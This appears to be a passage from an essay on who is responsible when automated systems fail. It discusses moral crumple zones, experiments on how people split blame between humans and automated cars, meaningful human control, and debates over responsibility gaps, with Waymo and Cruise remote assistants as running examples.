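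The second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the automation handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The stall warning stopped at extreme angles and sounded again whenever a pilot began to make the right correction. Airbus knew about the icing problem and was replacing the sensors, but had not yet replaced those on this aircraft. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish thinks the certification rules encourage this focus, because an autopilot counts as working properly under them if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then fails, only the pilot can be at fault.

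The operators and pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish claims they received more blame than their limited control justified. Her evidence is mainly news coverage. The official reports on both accidents also discussed poor design or training.

Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the mid-1980s because of a software error. The press blamed the computer rather than the technicians, who couldn't have known about the error. Investigators had also traced it to the manufacturer before the story became public. A moral crumple zone is therefore more likely after a sudden, well-publicised accident in which the nearest person seems to have had a chance to prevent it. Elish was worried about the safety driver in Uber's fatal crash four years before the driver became the only person convicted over it.

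Being out of sight partly protects remote assistants from public blame. The one in Austin remained anonymous, and Waymo took most of the criticism. Assistants face a greater risk of blame inside the company, where logs can identify them but may not show who wrote a confusing question.

### How people divide blame in experiments

If Elish is right, people will blame the human too much when a person and a machine both fail. Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), tested how Americans divide the blame. In most of their five studies, participants read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver meant to correct the first one's mistakes. Either driver could be a human or a machine.

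In one kind of story, the main driver was on a safe course, and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. In the other, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian, and the second driver did nothing. Participants rated the drivers on 100-point scales. In most studies, they rated both how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death.

When only one driver had made a mistake, that driver scored far higher, by about 64 points in the first study. It made no reliable difference whether the driver was a human or a machine. When both had made mistakes, the human scored higher:

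| Study | People in the comparison | What they read | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short stories | 17 |
| 2 | 382 | Short stories | 17 |
| 3 | 389 | Stories in which the car must hit one person or five | 4 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 11 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US | Realistic newspaper articles | 3 |

Awad and colleagues emphasise that the result was in the same direction every time. They warn that juries may be too lenient with carmakers, and suggest that governments should set safety standards instead. But the difference was less than 3 points in the only representative sample, so the 17-point difference among paid online workers is a poor guide to what a typical jury would do.

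The effect on the machine's own score may matter more to companies. In the second study, a machine that drove alone scored 76, but the score fell to 60 when a person was supposed to monitor it and did nothing to help. Having someone else to blame doesn't fully explain the drop. In the first study, a machine that was the main driver scored 68 when another machine monitored it and 57 when a person did, even though both monitors failed in the same way. A company might therefore reduce how much the public blames its software by adding a human supervisor who makes the car no safer.

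These results may not apply directly to remote assistants. The person in a shared-control car is its user, whereas a remote assistant works for the company and sees the street through a camera. People might excuse an assistant because of the poor view, or blame them more because answering correctly was their whole job. Researchers could test this by placing the second driver in these stories in an office and varying the number of seconds the driver has to respond.

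The Austin case is closest to the stories with one mistake, because the car had stopped correctly before the assistant gave the wrong answer. Readers who knew only those facts would probably blame the assistant. If the software had proposed a dangerous path and an assistant had approved it, both would have been wrong, and readers would probably blame the software less than if it had acted alone. The dairy managers who held an operator fully responsible for obeying a false alert made the kind of judgement that Elish describes.

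### Meaningful human control in a few seconds

A system could avoid both a responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone if the people who answer for it really controlled it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out two conditions for this. Both are requirements for a system's design:

- *Tracking*: the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
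- *Tracing*: it must be possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person, in its design or its use, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for it.

Neither condition requires a person to steer or to approve each action. A car that always waits for school buses could satisfy the tracking condition without any remote assistant, while a car that drives past a school bus because of an assistant's answer might fail it.

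The moral reason for asking about the school bus in Austin was that children might be crossing. An assistant who cares about those children can affect the car only through the answers on the screen. If the only answers are "yes" and "no", an assistant who isn't sure can't make the car wait. Doubt is a good reason to wait, so in that case the system fails to track a reason that matters.

The assistant is also a poor candidate for tracing, because they may not have realised what "no" could lead to. The engineers who wrote the question and programmed the car's response to each answer had far more time to think about the consequences. The system could therefore satisfy the tracing condition through the engineers, even if the assistant understood very little.

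Some fairly simple changes would give the assistant more control. The screen could state what the car will do after each answer and include a "can't tell" button that keeps the car where it is. These changes would slow some requests down, but they would also make it fairer to blame an assistant who still answered carelessly.

The tracing condition may be too easy to satisfy on paper, since a company could name one well-informed executive and claim that every outcome traces back to that person. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, defend a similar arrangement they call "blank check" responsibility, in which a high-ranking person agrees in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This ensures that someone has to answer and may make that person more careful about deploying the weapon. But a promise to accept blame doesn't give anyone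 more control, and Thompson warns of officials who "take responsibility" and suffer no consequences.

### Is the gap overstated?

The philosophers Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argue that our ordinary ideas about responsibility can still deal with these technologies, and there is a good case for this. A company that releases software with a known fault is to blame for taking that risk. If everyone took reasonable care and something still went wrong, the harm was an accident, like a crash caused by a brake that failed just after a proper inspection. Nobody is to blame for such a crash, but that doesn't make it a puzzle for moral philosophy.

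The best reply comes from Sparrow, who accepts that accidents happen but objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible. If robotaxis regularly caused serious harm without anyone being at fault, it would be wrong to treat each case as separate bad luck. But someone would have chosen to keep operating them despite that record. The reply therefore supports blaming the company's leaders more than it supports concluding that nobody is responsible.

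Sparrow's argument assumes that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm. Himmelreich (2019) denies this and argues that people can be responsible because they are in command. Waymo's managers had this kind of control in Austin, since they could have kept the cars away from schools at busy times.

One can object that this control is very coarse. A commander who could have kept the weapon out of use is responsible for deploying it, which may be a much less serious wrong than choosing to bomb prisoners. Command is also divided in a large company, so the manager who could have kept the cars away from schools may not have been the one who approved the assistants' questions. Himmelreich's argument is strongest when one person has both the authority to stop the system and good evidence that it is dangerous.

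In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard rejects the gap for another reason. He describes moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. Holding someone responsible can mean tracing an act to their character, demanding an explanation or imposing a sanction, and one of these may be appropriate when the others aren't. After a robotaxi crash, the company can owe the victim a full explanation even if no employee deserves to be punished.

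This distinction is useful, but it doesn't remove every gap. The victim's family may want to know who was to blame, and being told that nobody was won't satisfy them. If Tigard's flexible practice also includes correcting the machine, that may prevent another crash, but few people would accept it as a substitute for blame.

In some cases we don't know enough to say who is responsible. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the usual concept of a responsibility gap with two narrower ones. *Epistemic responsibility gaps* concern what people can know about who is responsible, and *control misalignments* concern who has control. The missing evidence of what Cruise's remote staff saw on the evening of the dragging is a gap of the first kind. Better records would close that kind of gap without any change to our ideas about responsibility.

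The sceptics have the stronger case where companies use remote assistants, because people at those companies decide what the assistants are asked, how the work is staffed and what happens when nobody answers. Thompson's problem is harder for them to dismiss. If ten people each make a small mistake and someone dies as a result, all ten can be slightly to blame without anyone being responsible for something as serious as a death.

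### Might some gaps be welcome?

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) argues that people shouldn't always try to close responsibility gaps. Some choices are tragic because every option involves a serious moral loss. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. Danaher describes three ways of coping. The doctors can persuade themselves that the choice isn't tragic, leave it to someone else, or make it themselves and live with the psychological consequences. They could hand the choice to a machine without burdening another person, but only if society accepts that nobody is fully responsible for the result.

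This may spare a doctor suffering, and the patient's family could still be compensated. As a review in Jotwell points out, Danaher focuses more on moral responsibility than on legal liability. The main difficulty is that someone still has to choose the machine and the rule it follows. If that rule gives priority to the younger patient, the hospital's managers have made the tragic choice in advance for everyone who will need the ventilator. They may find this easier than choosing between two people in front of them, but they are still responsible for the rule.

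Few of the questions that remote assistants answer are tragic in this sense. Whether a bus has its lights flashing, for example, has a right answer, and giving it doesn't require sacrificing anyone's life. A responsibility gap there would spare the assistant some guilt, but a clearer picture and a "can't tell" button would do the same and also make a wrong answer less likely.
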